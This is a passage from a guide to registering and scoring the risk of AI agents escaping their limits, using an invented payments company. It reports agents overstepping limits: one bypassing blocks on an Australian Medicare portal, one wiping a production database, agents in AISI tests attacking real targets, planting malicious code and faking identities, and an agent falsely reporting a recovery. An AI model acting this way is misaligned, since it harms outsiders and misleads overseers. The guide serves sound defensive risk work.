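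Outsiders harmed by an agent may have no contract with anyone involved. In an internal OpenAI evaluation in June 2026, an agent looked for information on public medical spending in Australia. On 18 June it got round repeated blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that these included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. OpenAI discovered the activity in a review in August. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the first access.

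Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. By his account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". The 84 days consist of two delays with different causes. OpenAI noticed the activity at some point in August, after 44 to 74 days, and took another 10 to 40 days to send the email. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, and a control owner is responsible for that. Whoever has to tell outsiders is responsible for the second. OpenAI attributes the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That is a reasonable ground for withholding a full account, but a brief warning requires far fewer facts.

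The Australian side was slow too. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, acknowledged that staff checked the mailbox once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes. Services Australia reported the incident to the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The daily check explains perhaps one day of the five-day delay, and a weekend two more. The prime minister's office did not hear until the following weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Government systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will examine why.

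The payments company could send or receive such an email. It needs someone whose job is to warn others if its agent reaches their systems. It also needs an address for incoming warnings, and someone who reads them promptly and knows how to escalate them.

### What a contract can settle

A customer buying an agent, or the model behind one, can settle some of this in advance. Hunton's *“Rogue” AI Agents*, another law firm's briefing, recommends that customers define what the agent may do, limit what it may do alone, and require approval for sensitive actions. It also recommends contract terms on security, incident notification, audit rights, model changes and liability.

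For the payments company, notice of model changes may be the most valuable of these, because the supplier could replace the model overnight and leave the scores in entry 14 out of date. An incident clause should give a deadline in hours and the name and telephone number of a person at the company. Akerman advises customers to check that their liability and breach notification terms, and their cyber insurance, apply when the agent itself exposes the data without a hacker involved. If an agent leaks records through access it legitimately has, a supplier or insurer could argue that no "unauthorised access" took place.

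Other parts of the risk stay with the customer. The payments company created all three weaknesses in entry 14 itself, so the supplier would have a good argument against paying for the results. Hunton describes an incident in which the agent got in through vulnerable code that a customer had published, so the platform provider itself was reportedly not compromised. Even if a supplier does pay, the compensation may cover a merchant's lost sales, but it cannot make leaked card details private again.

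Support terms are easy to overlook. Akerman reports that in February 2026 a coding agent wiped an education platform's production database and its automated backups. The database served more than 100,000 students, and the developer recovered the data only after upgrading to premium cloud support and waiting 24 hours. Before an incident, a company that processes payments should find out what level of support it has bought.

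Both law firms advise customers, and neither shows how often suppliers agree to such terms. A mid-sized customer may have to accept a large supplier's standard contract. If so, the risk manager should record the missing terms as gaps, and the risk owner can make up for some of them by limiting what the agent can reach.

### Signs of failed ownership

If the owner field names a team, no particular person has to act on the risk, though a team may seem a safer choice because it remains in place when people resign or go on holiday. Even NIST gives "Program Office" as the owner in a sample risk profile. A quick way to check ownership is to telephone the owner and ask what the entry is about.

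An owner without authority is harder to spot because the register looks complete. The owner may be a conscientious analyst who writes the quarterly update but has to ask two managers before changing a permission. Asking when the owner last restricted the agent or spent money on its safeguards usually reveals the problem. An owner who has never done either may still be the right person, but somebody should check whether they have the authority to do both.

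An agent can also keep running after the engineer who set it up leaves the company, if its account still works. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal an agent's secret keys when organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them poorly, and an agent without an owner has nobody to change its keys. Akerman notes that agents can create scheduled jobs and background processes without telling anyone, so a successor may not find everything that is running. The simplest remedy is for the company to add agents to the checklist for departing staff, and to suspend any agent that nobody has agreed to take over by its owner's last day.

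If nobody is assigned to warn outsiders, the company may not notice until a warning is needed. A short exercise will reveal the gap. Participants are told that it is Saturday and the agent has reached a merchant's server, and they have to say who will call the merchant. If they suggest looking up an email address on the merchant's website, that plan would repeat what happened in the Medicare case.

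### The payments company's owners

The company fills in the owner fields as follows. The people, like the company, are invented.

| Role | Who | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Janet Doyle, chief technology officer | Can switch the agent off and controls the database platform's budget |
| Backup | Martin Pugh, her deputy | Has the same powers when she is away |
| Risk manager | Denise Hall, technology risk manager | Has the time and knowledge to follow the response and maintain the detail record |
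| Agent owner | Paul Reeve, database team leader | His team wrote the authorised scope and requests the tasks |
| Control owner, permissions | Irene Foss, access management | Does not report to Reeve, so can refuse his requests for wider rights |
| Control owner, network limits and monitoring | Colin Marsh, network security | Runs both in production and in the test environment |
| Control owner, backups | Gail Tranter, infrastructure | Can test a restore without the agent |
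| Authority to stop the agent | The database engineer and the security analyst on duty | Somebody is awake at all hours, and either can disable the agent's account |
| Warning outsiders | Frances Webb, general counsel | Knows the company's legal duties and can call a merchant or regulator without further approval |

Doyle is the technology chief, and she also heads the business that benefits from the agent, since it does work that her database administrators would otherwise do. If the agent answered customers' questions instead, the head of customer service would be a better risk owner. The other serious candidate was the head of payments. She would face the merchants after an outage, but she does not run the database platform and could only ask Doyle to restrict the agent. The company consults her on the impact score instead, and she may ask the engineer on duty to stop the agent.

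Most of the losses in entry 14 would fall outside Doyle's division, so she might underrate them, and the chief risk officer has to challenge her figures with that in mind. Owning the risk also doesn't entitle her to accept whatever remains of it, since that may need someone more senior. The security chief owns item 61 in the cyber register.

Tranter's role exists because checking backups is one of the agent's tasks. The agent could report that a broken backup is fine, just as Replit's agent gave a false report about recovery, so she restores a sample herself.

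Stopping the agent is the only role the company assigns to a post rather than a named person, because the person on duty changes with each shift. The duty rota lists who holds the post on each shift. After a stop, only Doyle or Pugh may restart the agent, and only after the security analyst has explained to them what the logs show.

The register's owner field contains only "Janet Doyle (backup: Martin Pugh)". Hall records the other names and their telephone numbers in the risk detail record, along with the supplier's incident contact.

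## Scoring with rating scales

Janet Doyle now owns entry 14, but its likelihood, impact and exposure fields are still empty. To fill these fields, many organisations rate how likely the event is and how bad it would be, each from 1 to 5, then multiply the two ratings to get a score between 1 and 25. A grid of the 25 combinations, usually coloured from green to red, is called a risk matrix or heat map. The method appeals mostly because it is quick and needs hardly any data, but these are also reasons to be careful with the results.

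### A scale with stated bands

Many scales use only words, such as "unlikely" or "major". Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a management blog post, cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people interpreted such terms very differently, even with guidance on their meaning. If one committee member takes "unlikely" to mean 2% and another 20%, they can choose the same rating while disagreeing about how likely the event is. The payments company therefore gives each rating a numerical band.

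| Rating | Likelihood in a year | Loss to the company | Harm to outsiders | Legal breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $50,000 | Nobody outside is worse off | None |
| 2 | 1–5% | $50,000 to $500,000 | Brief inconvenience to a few merchants or customers | One that the company can correct without reporting it |
| 3 | 5–20% | $500,000 to $5 million | Many merchants lose some hours of sales, or up to 10,000 people's data leaks | One that the company must report to a regulator or to customers |
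| 4 | 20–50% | $5 million to $50 million | Many merchants lose days of sales, or up to a million people's data leaks | One that leads to heavy fines or limits on the business |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $50 million | Merchants go out of business, or more than a million people's data leaks | One that costs the company its licence or leads to prosecution |

The two ratings have to describe the same event. Combining the likelihood of any occurrence with the loss from the worst one imaginable makes every risk look severe. Entry 14 covers everything from one exposed record to the whole cardholder table, so the company rates a typical occurrence and describes the worst case in the risk detail record.

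The last three columns all measure impact, and the highest of them sets the impact rating. Suppose the agent leaks the card details of 30,000 people, and the company spends $40,000 on the response. The leak rates 1 for loss, 4 for harm to outsiders and 3 for the legal breach, because the company has to report it, so its impact rating is 4. Averaging the three ratings would give less than 3, making the leak look less serious because it cost the company little. Adding them would count a fine twice, as both a legal matter and a loss.

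The highest-rating rule requires someone to decide that a leak of 10,000 people's data is about as serious as a loss of $5 million. Leadership should make this value judgement before anyone scores a particular risk. If one column determines nearly every score in the register, its bands are probably too strict compared with the others.

### GovTech's two worked cases

Khoo and colleagues also recommend five-point scales, from minimal to catastrophic for impact and from very rare to very likely for likelihood. Impact depends on the field the agent works in, what people use it for, how sensitive its data is and how critical the system is. Likelihood depends on how easily someone could repeat the failure and how much access an attacker would need. The organisation then sets a minimum score on each scale and drops any risk that scores below either one. The remaining risks need explicit safeguards.

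Khoo and colleagues try this on two invented agents. One is a research agent that plans a web search, carries it out and compiles a report. Of the risks in GovTech's register, 38 apply to it, including the risk that a malicious website could contain hidden instructions. They rate that risk's impact 4, because a manipulated agent could do damage beyond its own system, and its likelihood 5, because the attack has worked in several real cases and needs no access to the system. Keeping only the risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood leaves ten, with 17 controls for the team to adopt or adapt.

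The coding agent builds simple web applications for people who cannot program, and puts them in a staging environment for testing. It has more capabilities, so 48 risks apply. Its more cautious owner sets both minimums at 3, which leaves 25 risks. One is that the agent deletes database tables or files, which gets an impact of 3 because the applications never go into production.

Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood of such a deletion as 4 because Replit's agent had done the same thing. But in the same sentence they call such failures "relatively rare and not easily reproduced", which sounds more like a 2. On the payments company's scale, a 4 would mean a 20% to 50% chance per year. Without probability bands like this one, readers cannot tell whether they disagree with the rating or only with the wording.

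The published figures also do not quite match. The detailed table for the research agent has 28 rows and keeps nine risks, and it rates the risk of missing decision records twice, once with an impact of 1 and once with 2. The coding agent has 48 risks, but the register contains only 46. These slips probably come from successive drafts and do not undermine the method, but they show how easily ratings become inconsistent when people keep them in more than one place.

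Using two minimums is a more serious weakness. At the research agent's thresholds, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 drops out, while one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 stays. On its own scale, the payments company could drop a 15% chance of losing $60 million, which averages $9 million a year, and keep a 25% chance of losing $1 million, which averages $250,000. This does not happen in the published example because no risk there has an impact of 5. But it could easily happen with containment failures, since the worst are also likely to be the rarest.

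Khoo and colleagues set the minimums because few teams could act on 48 risks at once. Their framework also includes basic safeguards for every agent, whatever the ratings. A company can keep every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely, apply the two minimums to the rest, and still have a short list.

### Scores for the agent itself

Other methods rate the agent rather than particular events. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Five concern what the agent may do: its freedom from supervision, the scope of its decisions, the actions it may take, the systems it can reach and its control over other agents. Three concern its data: how sensitive the data is, what someone could infer by combining it, and the routes by which it could leave. The other four are how many people a failure would affect,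 whether errors build up over time, how long the agent remembers things, and whether anyone can undo its actions.

One rating of 3 is enough to put an agent in the top tier, and so is full autonomy. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low ratings should offset a high one. In their example, an agent that only advises people averages 1.42, but it reaches the top tier because it handles regulated data. The payments company's rule for impact works in the same way. (The framework also uses the average to separate the low and medium tiers, but it never makes a difference. An average of 1.5 requires at least one rating of 2, and a single 2 already puts the agent in the medium tier.)

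The payments company's agent also handles regulated data, so it would be in the top tier, as would many others. Of the seven sample agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are in the top tier and none in the lowest. A company can therefore use the method to identify which agents deserve a close look, but not to decide which of those to look at first.

Liu and colleagues call their sample scores illustrative, acknowledge that different people may reach different results, and report no test on real systems. One of their scores is doubtful. An agent that makes purchases and payments gets a 1 for the actions it may take, the rating for an agent that only reads or advises. The rubric reserves a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, and that score would move the agent from the medium tier to the top one.

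Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a "degree of autonomy" score for agents at financial firms:

Score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool complexity

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm the agent could do. The business owner sets it and the chief risk officer countersigns. Autonomy runs from 1, when a person approves every action, to 5, when nobody reviews individual actions. For tool complexity, each tool adds 0.5 points for reading internal data, 1 for reading outside data, 2.5 for making reversible changes and 5 for making irreversible ones. The total is capped at 20 so that a long list of harmless tools cannot dominate the score. One sample agent with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2, whereas adding its tool points to the product of impact and autonomy would give 32.

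The highest possible score is 38. Scores of 28.5 and above are Tier 1, those from 15.2 to below 28.5 are Tier 2, and the rest are Tier 3. Tier 1 is the riskiest here but the safest in the TrustX framework, so a company that uses both should specify which system each "Tier 1" entry in its register refers to.

For the payments company's agent, an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 4 seem reasonable, since it changes live databases and people review only the exceptions. Its four kinds of maintenance add up to a tool score of 10.5: 0.5 for checking backups, 2.5 each for indexes and queries, and 5 for changing table structures. The total score is 0.6 × (9 × 4) + 0.4 × 10.5 = 25.8, which is in Tier 2. If people stopped reviewing the exceptions, autonomy would rise to 5 and the total to 31.2, which is in Tier 1.

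Human approval greatly lowers an agent's score under this formula. An agent with an impact of 10 and the maximum points for tools scores only 14 if a person approves every action, which puts it in the safest tier. That may be fair as long as the approval works, but a containment failure may consist of the agent acting without the approval it needs. Its low score would then depend on a safeguard that had failed.

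Narayanan and Nagaraj tried their system in a simulation of 17 agents. They studied how one agent's failure affects the agents that depend on it and how to detect changes in an agent's reasoning. The simulation does not show whether agents with higher scores cause more harm.

The third method, AIVSS, comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) and measures the severity of security weaknesses in AI agents. It starts from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws, and then takes account of ten features of agents, such as autonomy, memory, tool use and interaction with other agents.

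*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, shows how version 0.5 of AIVSS worked. The assessor gave each of ten features one of three values, the highest being 1, and added them up to get a score out of 10. The system averaged this with the CVSS score, then adjusted the result for how mature the threat was and what safeguards existed. In one case, the features added up to 5.0 and the final score was 6.7.

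Averaging can make a flaw look less serious in an agent than in ordinary software. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9 in an agent whose features add up to 3 would get a 6 before the adjustments. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. This version has what OWASP calls an "amplification formulation", so anyone who compares AIVSS scores should check which version produced them. It also includes a caveat about ordinal scales, on which a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. OWASP ranks its core risks by experts' assessment of their severity. This is a reasonable way to start in a new field, but scores still need to be checked against real incidents, and no such check appears to exist yet for any of the three methods.

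None of these scales can fill the likelihood field of entry 14, because they measure what an agent could do or how bad a flaw in it would be, not how often something will go wrong. They are most useful earlier, when a company with forty agents has to decide which ones need an entry. Even then, a person should make the decision. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for planning how to deploy agents, lets organisations keep their own risk scales but does not let a score mechanically determine how much independence an agent gets.

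### How AI developers rate their models

Developers of the most advanced models instead set capability thresholds. A model that reaches a set level of ability, for instance at carrying out cyberattacks, needs stronger safeguards. For the risk that a model might act against its developer's intentions, Anthropic gives an overall rating in words and argues for it.

In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by the model as "very low but not negligible", partly because it did not believe that the model had dangerous goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. It also listed safeguards such as internal monitoring.

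An argument of this kind has an advantage over a bare score such as "9", because it has steps that a critic can examine and attack. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* does this for a later model, using the system card, which is the report a developer publishes about a model's tests. The critique finds places where Anthropic bases a reassuring conclusion on a comparison or test that its own findings put in doubt, and it includes the "very low" rating among the verdicts that need care. It does not claim that the model is unsafe.

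A rating label can stay the same while the risk rises. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave the same rating, based partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model already rated "very low". It added that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, a qualification the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 5*. Because the label has no stated band, outsiders cannot tell how far the risk had risen.

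The payments company should not convert its supplier's "very low" into a likelihood of 1. The supplier is rating the model's own tendencies. It does not know about the administrator passwords in the company's old scripts, and its rating does not cover an employee who asks the agent to export records. The company could still copy the supplier's practice of recording the argument for each rating, including what would prove it wrong.

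### Cox's criticism of risk matrices, and the replies

The risk analyst Tony Cox published the best-known criticism of risk matrices in 2008. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends them, summarises it fairly. Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, less than 10% in some cases. It gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also argued that people cannot use such categories to allocate money effectively, and that different people will fill in the same matrix differently.

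The payments company's own scale has the same problem. A 6% chance of losing $0.6 million averages $36,000 a year, and a 19% chance of losing $4.9 million averages $931,000. Both risks have a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 3, so both score 9, although the second has an average annual loss about 26 times as large.

Scores can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 60% annual chance of losing $60,000 averages $36,000 a year and scores 10 (likelihood 5, impact 2). A 0.9% annual chance of losing $100 million averages $900,000 a year but scores only 5 (likelihood 1, impact 5). Multiplying the ratings treats a step on either scale the same, even though one step up the impact scale means roughly ten times the loss and one step up the likelihood scale multiplies the chance by much less.

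Cox claims that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random. According to Eight to Late (2009), this can happen when likelihood falls as impact rises, which is quite common because many organisations face frequent small problems and rare large ones. These problems all score near the middle of the matrix, so their order depends mostly on where someone drew the boundaries between bands. An agent's failures probably follow this pattern too, with many blocked attempts and minor breaches for every serious leak.

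Julian Talbot replies that matrices work well for presenting complex data and for getting timely results in a workshop with a good facilitator. He agrees that they can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. In a later article, he objects to the scales in Cox's paper. He says its only table of consequences is a poor example and it has no proper table of likelihoods. Better definitions help people mean the same thing by a rating, but they do not fix the other problems, since the two risks that both score 9 come from a scale with exact bands.

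Talbot's first reply is stronger. When the head of payments gives a score of 4 and the database team leader gives a 2, they have to explain their scores and may find that one was thinking of merchants and the other of backups. A workshop can be worth holding for this discussion even if nobody uses the score afterwards.

A matrix can also separate the highest risks from the lowest. On the payments company's scale, when the loss column sets the impact, any risk that scores 15 or more has an average loss of at least $250,000 a year, and any that scores 3 or less has an average loss of at most $50,000. A committee can therefore safely treat a 20 as more urgent than a 2, but not a 10 as more urgent than a 5.

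Most ratings fall between the extremes of the scale. Eight to Late cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. If most risks have nearly the same rating, one person can move a risk far up the list by changing a 3 to a 4.

Commsrisk's *Are You Still Using Risk Matrices?* quotes a different objection from John Bugalla and James Kallman, who consider registers and heat maps useful to organisations that want only to respond to known threats, but inadequate for those that also want to learn about emerging ones. Agents are an emerging risk, so the objection applies to all of entry 14, including its score. But the company still has to compare the risks it already knows about, so the objection is a reason to also look for new risks elsewhere, for example with a separate list of plausible scenarios.

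This suggests using ratings to sort risks roughly and bring out disagreements, and using numerical estimates for decisions about money. If two risks have similar scores and the company can afford to deal with only one, it should compare their expected annual losses. A risk's expected annual loss is the number of times the event is likely to occur in a year multiplied by its average cost.

### The payments company's rating

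The cyber team scores the likelihood in item 61 as 3, a 5% to 20% chance a year, and entry 14 has the same score. The team rejects a 2 because the agent has wider rights than it needs and can reach passwords. It also rejects a 4, because the agent does only four kinds of work, cannot browse the internet, and works on a network that Colin Marsh's team monitors. The team acknowledges that the score is a judgement based on few comparable cases.

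Doyle then proposes the impact of a typical occurrence, after consulting the people who would deal with the consequences.

| Field | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3 | Wide rights and exposed passwords, but narrow tasks and a monitored network |
| Loss to the company | 3 | Recovery work, lost fees and legal costs would probably exceed $500,000 |
| Harm to outsiders | 3 | Many merchants could lose some hours of sales, or several thousand people's data could leak |
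| Legal breach | 3 | The company would have to report an exposure of cardholder data |
| Exposure | 9 | Likelihood 3 × impact 3 |

Since all three impact ratings are 3, the impact is 3 and the current score is 9. The chief risk officer asks why harm to outsiders is not rated 4, given that the database holds data on far more than 10,000 people. Doyle answers that a typical occurrence would involve part of one table. The chief risk officer accepts this on condition that the detail record also describes a leak of the whole cardholder table, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1. That leak would score only 5, so anyone sorting the register by score would overlook it.

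Denise Hall, the risk manager, enters the three figures in the register and labels the score "current". She adds the reasons for each rating to the detail record, with a note that a 9 on this scale can mean an average loss of anything from $25,000 to $1 million a year.

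## Estimating likelihood and loss in numbers

Entry 14's score of 9 is enough to sort the register roughly. But Janet Doyle needs an estimate in dollars to tell whether a new safeguard is worth its price, and the finance department needs one to tell how much money to set aside.

The usual measure is the expected annual loss, which is the number of incidents per year times their average cost. A $10,000 mishap that happens every week costs $520,000 a year, while a $5 million disaster that happens once in 20 years averages $250,000 a year.

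### The FAIR method

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is the best-known method for making such estimates in information security. It splits a risk into how often a loss occurs and how much each loss costs, then splits both again until it reaches quantities that somebody can estimate. The number of attempts a year is how often a threat comes into contact with the asset, multiplied by the chance that it then acts. Multiplying the attempts by the chance that one gets past the safeguards gives the number of losses a year. FAIR divides the cost into primary losses, such as the company's own repairs, and secondary losses, such as fines and lawsuits, which depend on how other people react.

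Analysts mostly apply FAIR to human attackers, but it also suits an agent well. Each of the payments company's 20,000 tasks counts as a contact, and the agent "acts" when it tries to go outside its scope.

The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, objects to treating multiplied ratings as quantification. Its letter to NIST, published in the Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* (2025), discusses "semi-quantitative" methods, which attach numbers to ratings. NIST's draft appeared to class these as quantitative, and the Institute wanted a separate category. It also asked NIST to state impact in money from the start, because the sample register scored impact as a fraction and needed an extra step to convert the result into dollars.

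The Institute has an obvious interest in the answer, but it is right about the arithmetic. A rating of 3 is a label for a band, so the 9 from 3 × 3 has no unit and can't be compared with the price of a safeguard.

NIST adopted part of the letter's advice. In the final version of the companion report, IR 8286A, Quinn and colleagues recommend estimation workshops, calibration training, sensitivity analysis and comparing forecasts with outcomes. Their wording is nearly identical to the letter's, so the two documents are not independent sources for this advice. But the sample register in the main report still does not state impact in money.

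### The payments company's estimate

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20,000 tasks × 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Occurrences a year | 2 × 10% | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 1 − e^(−0.2) | 18% |
| Average loss per occurrence | ($0.2 million + 4 × $1 million + $6 million) / 6 | $1.7 million |
| Expected annual loss | 0.2 × $1.7 million | $340,000 |

An attempt is a task in which the agent tries to go outside its scope, whether or not anyone prompted it. The company estimates that one attempt in ten gets past the safeguards and loses or exposes a customer record, which entry 14 counts as an occurrence. That makes one occurrence every five years on average. The chance of at least one occurrence in a given year is 18% rather than 20% because a few years would have two or more. This assumes that one occurrence does not make another more likely. The result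 only just fits the cyber team's likelihood rating of 3, since 0.23 occurrences a year would put it in the next band.

The 10% looks like a guess. It is easier to check with an event tree, a diagram that follows an attempt through each safeguard in turn, with a probability at each branch. If the agent's permissions let through half of its attempts, the network limits miss 40% of those, and people fail to stop half of what remains in time, the result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. Each percentage must cover only the attempts that got past the previous safeguard, because an agent that has beaten one may be better than average at beating the next.

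Doyle and her colleagues give three figures for the loss. The low figure, $200,000, would cover restoring part of a table after a short interruption. They think $1 million is most likely. The high figure, $6 million, would cover a leak of several thousand people's data with a long legal aftermath. The formula in the table counts the most likely figure four times. Quinn and colleagues also offer a plain average of the three, which would give $2.4 million per occurrence and $480,000 a year. Neither weighting can be proved right for agents, so the company should at least use the same one throughout its register.

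Quinn and colleagues measure confidence in a three-point estimate by its standard deviation, which they calculate as the high figure minus the low one, divided by six. Here that comes to about $970,000. Going two standard deviations either side of the average, which is supposed to cover about 95% of cases, gives a range from a loss of $3.6 million to a *gain* of $230,000. The method assumes that losses spread evenly around the average, whereas a few containment failures will probably cost far more than the rest and none will make money. (NIST's own example has a different problem. Its figures of $35,000, $50,000 and $80,000 give a standard deviation of $7,500, but the confidence ranges it prints require $13,500.)

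### Simulating many years

In most years the company will lose nothing. Occasionally it will lose several times $340,000, but it will hardly ever lose $340,000 itself. A Monte Carlo simulation shows how the losses are spread. For each simulated year, a computer draws a random number of occurrences, draws a loss for each one from the estimated range, and adds them up. It repeats this perhaps 100,000 times and sorts the years from smallest to largest loss.

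With the company's inputs and a curve fitted to the three loss figures and their average, about 82% of years cost nothing, one in 20 costs $2.4 million or more, and one in 100 costs $3.9 million or more. A large company could treat a $2.4 million loss as a bad quarter, but a small one with the same expected annual loss might not survive it. The bad-year figure should therefore appear next to the average.

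A simulation cannot produce a loss that its inputs rule out. The company's high figure of $6 million excludes a leak of the whole cardholder table, which would cost over $50 million, so the chief risk officer insisted on describing that leak separately. If it cost $60 million and had a 0.5% chance of happening in a year, it would add $300,000 to the expected annual loss of $340,000. At 0.05%, it would add only $30,000. The company has no evidence for choosing between these probabilities, so it reports the large leak beside the $340,000 instead of adding a guess to that figure.

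### Which input matters most

Doubling the number of tasks, the attempt rate or the share of attempts that get through would double the expected annual loss to $680,000. Doubling the high loss figure would raise it to $540,000, while doubling the low one would add less than $7,000. But the company knows some of these inputs much better than others, so a fairer test is to vary each one across the range its staff find plausible.

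| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 20,000 | 18,000 to 25,000 | $306,000 to $425,000 |
| Tasks with an attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $34,000 to $3.4 million |
| Attempts that get through | 10% | 2% to 30% | $68,000 to $1 million |
| Low loss | $0.2 million | $0.1 million to $0.4 million | $337,000 to $347,000 |
| Most likely loss | $1 million | $0.5 million to $2 million | $273,000 to $473,000 |
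| High loss | $6 million | $3 million to $12 million | $240,000 to $540,000 |

The attempt rate matters far more than any other input. At 1 in 1,000, the company would expect two occurrences a year and have an 86% chance of at least one. Whether the low loss should be $200,000 or $300,000 matters too little to justify a meeting.

The average of such a wide range is also higher than its middle. If the company considered all three attempt rates (1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000) equally likely, its expected annual loss would be $1.26 million, because the highest rate raises the average far more than the lowest rate reduces it. The company can justify the middle estimate of $340,000 only if it thinks 1 in 1,000 is quite unlikely for an agent with such narrow tasks. It should record that belief, since the estimate depends on it.

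Varying one input at a time also understates the total uncertainty. In one of NIST's examples, security leaders put the chance of an attack on a payroll system at 50% to 70% and the loss at $1.7 million to $2.4 million. The report holds the chance at 60% and suggests an exposure of $1.02 million to $1.44 million. If the chance and the loss both vary, the range is $0.85 million to $1.68 million.

### Logs, near misses and experts

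The company's own logs are the best source for the attempt rate. They cover the agent the company uses, doing its actual tasks with its safeguards on, and the company knows how many tasks there were. Blocked attempts count toward the rate as near misses. If one attempt in ten succeeds, near misses will accumulate about nine times as fast as occurrences.

Even so, the number of logged attempts stays small for years. If the logs showed two attempts in 20,000 tasks, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 1 in 83,000 and 1 in 2,800 (a 95% confidence interval), which would put the expected annual loss between $41,000 and $1.2 million.

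A log search also finds only what somebody looks for. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. But a search for web addresses would not reveal an agent that read the wrong table. The payments company should also look for reads of cardholder data and for any use of an account other than the agent's own.

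Bayesian analysis, which Quinn and colleagues mention but do not explain in detail, combines such data with an earlier judgement. In a simple version, the company treats its starting estimate as if it had seen two attempts in 20,000 tasks. If the company logs six attempts in another 20,000 tasks next year, the new estimate is 8 in 40,000, or 1 in 5,000. The original judgement matters less each year as the company collects more data.

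The share of attempts that get through is easier to measure because the company doesn't have to wait for the agent to misbehave. A tester can use the agent's account to make 100 out-of-scope attempts on a copy of the system filled with invented records. If ten succeed, the true share is probably between 5% and 18%. The test takes a week and gives a useful estimate, although a capable agent may find routes that the tester missed.

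The company has to rely mainly on people's judgement to estimate losses. Quinn and colleagues suggest asking several experts, averaging their low, likely and high figures, and then tracking whose estimates prove accurate. They also recommend training people with bets. A lawyer who says she is 90% sure that a leak would cost between $1 million and $3 million should be equally happy to bet $100 on that range or on a draw with a 90% chance of winning. If she prefers the draw, her range is too narrow.

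Even expert estimates of likelihood can be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that the models ran without their usual safeguards, no security staff were there to respond, and a mistake in the router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

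The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The 10% in the payments company's calculation is especially likely to become outdated as models improve, because limits that stop today's model may not stop the one its supplier installs next spring.

### Test rates from the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, AISI gave agents a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

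Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, but the rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The runs were also not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

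AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. Nobody was watching the runs live. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

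A second AISI test, published in September, was entirely simulated. GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI's own listing gives the same ranking for Astra but not the percentages.

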